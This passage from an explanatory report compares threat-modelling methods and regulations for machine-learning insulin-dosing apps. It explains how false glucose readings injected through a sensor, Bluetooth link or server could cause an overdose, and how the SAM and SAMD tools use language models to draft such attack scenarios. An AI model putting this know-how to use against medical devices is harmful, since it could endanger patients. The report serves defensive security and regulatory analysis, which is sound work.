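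The main criticism still holds because none of the four methods requires a team to assess the whole system, including other companies' products. A careful team could diagram all of it and apply STRIDE or FMEA to every part. If a team diagrams only its own app, the assessment will look complete but leave out the meter.

### Working backwards from the harm

Many of the same researchers favour System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security, or STPA-Sec. It treats the product as part of a control system and starts from the harm, then works back to whatever could cause it. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe five steps, which might look like this for an app that recommends insulin:

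1. **Identify the unacceptable losses.** The patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
2. **Identify the hazards that could lead to them.** The patient has more insulin working than their glucose level calls for.
3. **List the control actions.** The app recommends a dose, the patient approves it and the pump delivers it.
4. **Work out when each action is unsafe.** Recommending a correction is unsafe if glucose is normal or low, or if the app has not subtracted an earlier dose.
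5. **Set constraints that prevent this.** The app might have to ask for a finger-stick test before a large correction, or the pump might have a maximum dose for any four-hour period.

In the fourth step, the analyst has to ask how the app could recommend a correction dose of insulin to someone whose glucose is 90 mg/dL. One answer is that the app received a false reading of 150 mg/dL. The analyst then traces that reading back through the server, phone, Bluetooth link and meter, regardless of which company made each one, and can identify the flaw in the meter as a possible cause of an overdose.

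Elnawawy and colleagues define risk as the probability that someone exploits a weakness, together with the resulting loss. STPA-Sec traces how the loss could happen but doesn't estimate the probability, so a company that found 50 possible causes would need another method to decide which to fix first. The analysis also depends on knowing what is inside other companies' products.

### What SAM and SAMD automate

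*SAM* (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the search for causes of unsafe actions. It provides a standard diagram with six parts: patient, sensor, machine-learning controller, interface device (such as a phone), actuator (such as a pump) and medical practitioner. The user adapts the diagram to the product and fills in questionnaires about the technologies in each connected device. SAM looks up those technologies in a public database of security flaws, and a large language model then describes how an attacker might use a flaw to feed the controller false data. The user still has to identify the hazards and unsafe actions.

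For d-Nav, SAM identified six weak points, including the glucose meter, the phone's operating system and several communication links. It also retrieved 593 database records for Wi-Fi, but it found them by keyword search, so the number isn't a count of flaws in equipment that d-Nav patients use.

SAMD, the 2026 successor, automates more of the work. It reads the product's documents to find the technologies, retrieves up to ten of the newest records for each, and uses a language model to select those that could allow false data. Another prompt turns each selected flaw into an attack scenario. Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it on five FDA-cleared products:

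| Product | Purpose | Flaws SAMD selected | Flaws people confirmed as relevant | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing | 17 | 8 | 100% |

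SAMD identified technologies with 100% precision, but this was almost guaranteed because the tool deletes any term missing from the product's documents, and the researchers counted any term that appeared there as correct. SAMD also found all 30 technologies the documents mentioned, which is more informative. However, the documents leave a lot out, including any details of d-Nav's firmware or hardware.

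People confirmed that 36 of the 57 flaws SAMD selected were relevant, a precision of 63.2%. Fewer than half of the flaws it selected for d-Nav were relevant. An analyst can discard irrelevant flaws, so missing a relevant one matters more. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 records that SAMD had rejected and found no mistakes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would still have missed them all about one time in 20. Taking only the newest records could also exclude older flaws that are still present in devices in use, such as BLURtooth.

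The 95.3% accuracy for scenarios is the average of the five percentages in the last column, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 of 36, or 89%.

Two language models, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios. They checked whether each step fitted the product's description and the recorded flaw, and whether it was relevant to false data injection. A scenario passed only if both models accepted every step. The result shows that most scenarios were consistent with the information SAMD had. Nobody tried an attack, so it remains untested whether one would work, and the judging didn't establish that an attack is likely. The judges could also miss the same problems as GPT-4o, which wrote the scenarios, particularly as OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-o3.

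SAMD's input for d-Nav listed "model inversion" as the attack on its algorithm. The judges passed all four d-Nav scenarios, even though model inversion extracts private information from a model and does not by itself change a dose.

People checked only five scenarios, one for each product, and found 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 18% of five-step scenarios would contain at least one mistake. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the output.

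SAMD's clearest advantage is speed. The researchers estimate that an analyst would need 5.5 hours to analyze IDx-DR, while SAMD took about three minutes. A manufacturer could therefore repeat the analysis whenever someone reports a new flaw in a compatible sensor.

### The rules in December 2026

The most important questions about false glucose readings are whether a rule requires testing with false sensor data and who is responsible when the sensor comes from another company.

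| Rule | Test with false sensor data? | Responsibility for another company's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| US law, section 524B | None named | Product's maker must cover "related systems" |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Cannot require one | Shared |
| US rule for interoperable CGMs | None named | Sensor's maker answers for its own accuracy and secure transmission |
| US rule for interoperable controllers | Only for data outside set limits | Controller's maker sets requirements and agrees a division of duties |
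| EU Medical Device Regulation | None named | Product's maker must show that the combination is safe |
| EU AI Act | Requires protection against manipulated inputs, but not yet for medical devices | AI system's provider must protect that system |

Congress added Section 524B to US medical device law in December 2022. It applies to products with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers need a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of the product's software components. The assurance must cover the device "and related systems", but the law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear how far a company must go in assessing another company's sensor. The software list doesn't resolve this, because it covers what is inside the product.

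The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how companies can meet the law. It treats connected devices as part of one system and warns that a threat to any part can make a product unsafe. Its recommendations, which cover threat modelling, interoperability and testing, are not binding. The February version made only minor changes, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

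Among their objections in 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that the FDA's earlier guidance focused on network-connected devices, so it could miss physical attacks such as electromagnetic interference. To address this gap, the current version also covers devices with no network connection.

Mitra and colleagues report that a 2025 FDA draft lists model evasion among the security threats to AI devices. This is the FDA's closest reference to the attack on glucose forecasts, but a draft does not bind manufacturers.

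Interoperable continuous glucose monitors (CGMs), which are designed to send readings to other companies' products, must meet 21 CFR 862.1355, set out in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). Manufacturers must compare the sensor with laboratory blood tests. When the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL, no matching blood sample may be below 70 mg/dL. For sensor readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, more than 99% must be within 40% of the blood value. An attack that reported 150 mg/dL when the true glucose was 90 mg/dL would make the reading 67% too high, an error the rule is meant to make very rare.

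The rule requires testing only on sensors that nobody has tampered with. For attacks, it requires only "a detailed strategy" for secure and reliable transmission, which does not cover values overwritten on the sensor itself. Manufacturers must also test substances that could distort readings, such as medicines, but have no equivalent duty to test deliberate interference.

The strictest US requirements are in 21 CFR 862.1356, which covers interoperable controllers for automated insulin delivery. The FDA created this class for Control-IQ in 2019 and warned at the time, according to MobiHealthNews, that attackers could exploit security flaws to cause incorrect insulin delivery. In February 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic software under the same class (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

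The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the controller to pair securely with other devices and normally accept glucose data only from CGMs cleared under the sensor rule. The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside specified limits. If those limits were 40 and 400 mg/dL, a manufacturer would satisfy this requirement by testing with a reading of 900, but the controller would still accept a false reading of 250 as normal.

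Omnipod 5 has a similar safeguard. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the system gives no more than the programmed background insulin, according to the product summary that Innolitics reproduces. It returns to full automation when it receives a valid glucose value. This protects against a lost signal, but a believable false reading would probably count as valid.

The controller must also record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and connections. This minimum list omits the glucose readings, which investigators would need to recognise an attack.

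These requirements apply to few machine-learning products. Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the automated insulin systems on the market used machine learning. Software that uses CGM data to recommend insulin changes belongs to a separate class, listed in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*. Such software can receive data through more routes. For example, according to a summary on Innolitics' website, Dexcom offers authorised software a cloud connection to its G7 sensor, but this connection is not intended for automated insulin delivery.

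The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software makers to manage information security risks and protect against unauthorised access. If a product is meant to work with other equipment, the whole combination has to be safe. This requirement addresses the problem of separate assessments more directly than section 524B does, but it doesn't prescribe a test with false readings.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to naming this attack. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product, which would include most software that sets or recommends insulin doses. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Even once they apply, a model that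 resists subtly altered readings could still accept a plainly false one.

### Who answers for another company's sensor

The controller rule takes the most practical approach to shared responsibility. The controller's maker must specify how well a sensor has to perform, have a strategy for ensuring that it does, and name the compatible devices on the label. It also needs a plan for dividing complaints, investigations and injury reports with the other manufacturers. These requirements keep the number of device combinations small. Mitra and colleagues list seven automated systems, each compatible with only one or two sensor models, so a manufacturer could realistically test every pairing.

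That would be harder for the maker of an app that accepts many sensors. The maker can't repair another company's sensor, but it can refuse readings from one with a known flaw, warn users or limit the dose. Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that the maker of the machine-learning software may still be liable for harm from manipulated inputs, because its product makes the clinical decision. They cite no court ruling, and the sensor's maker could be at fault too.

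The company that calculates the insulin dose is best placed to run the missing test because it can see both the reading and the resulting dose. It could add 20, 60 and 100 mg/dL to a simulated patient's readings, keeping the altered readings within the permitted range, and measure how low glucose falls. Bird and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their test rig for such assessments before or alongside clinical trials.

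Such a test would be useful even if nobody ever attacks a diabetes app. According to Mitra and colleagues, the makers of the Dario app had to correct versions that could log the same glucose reading twice, in a 2020 recall of 126,271 units. The false readings in the two Libre 3 recalls were not caused by attackers either.
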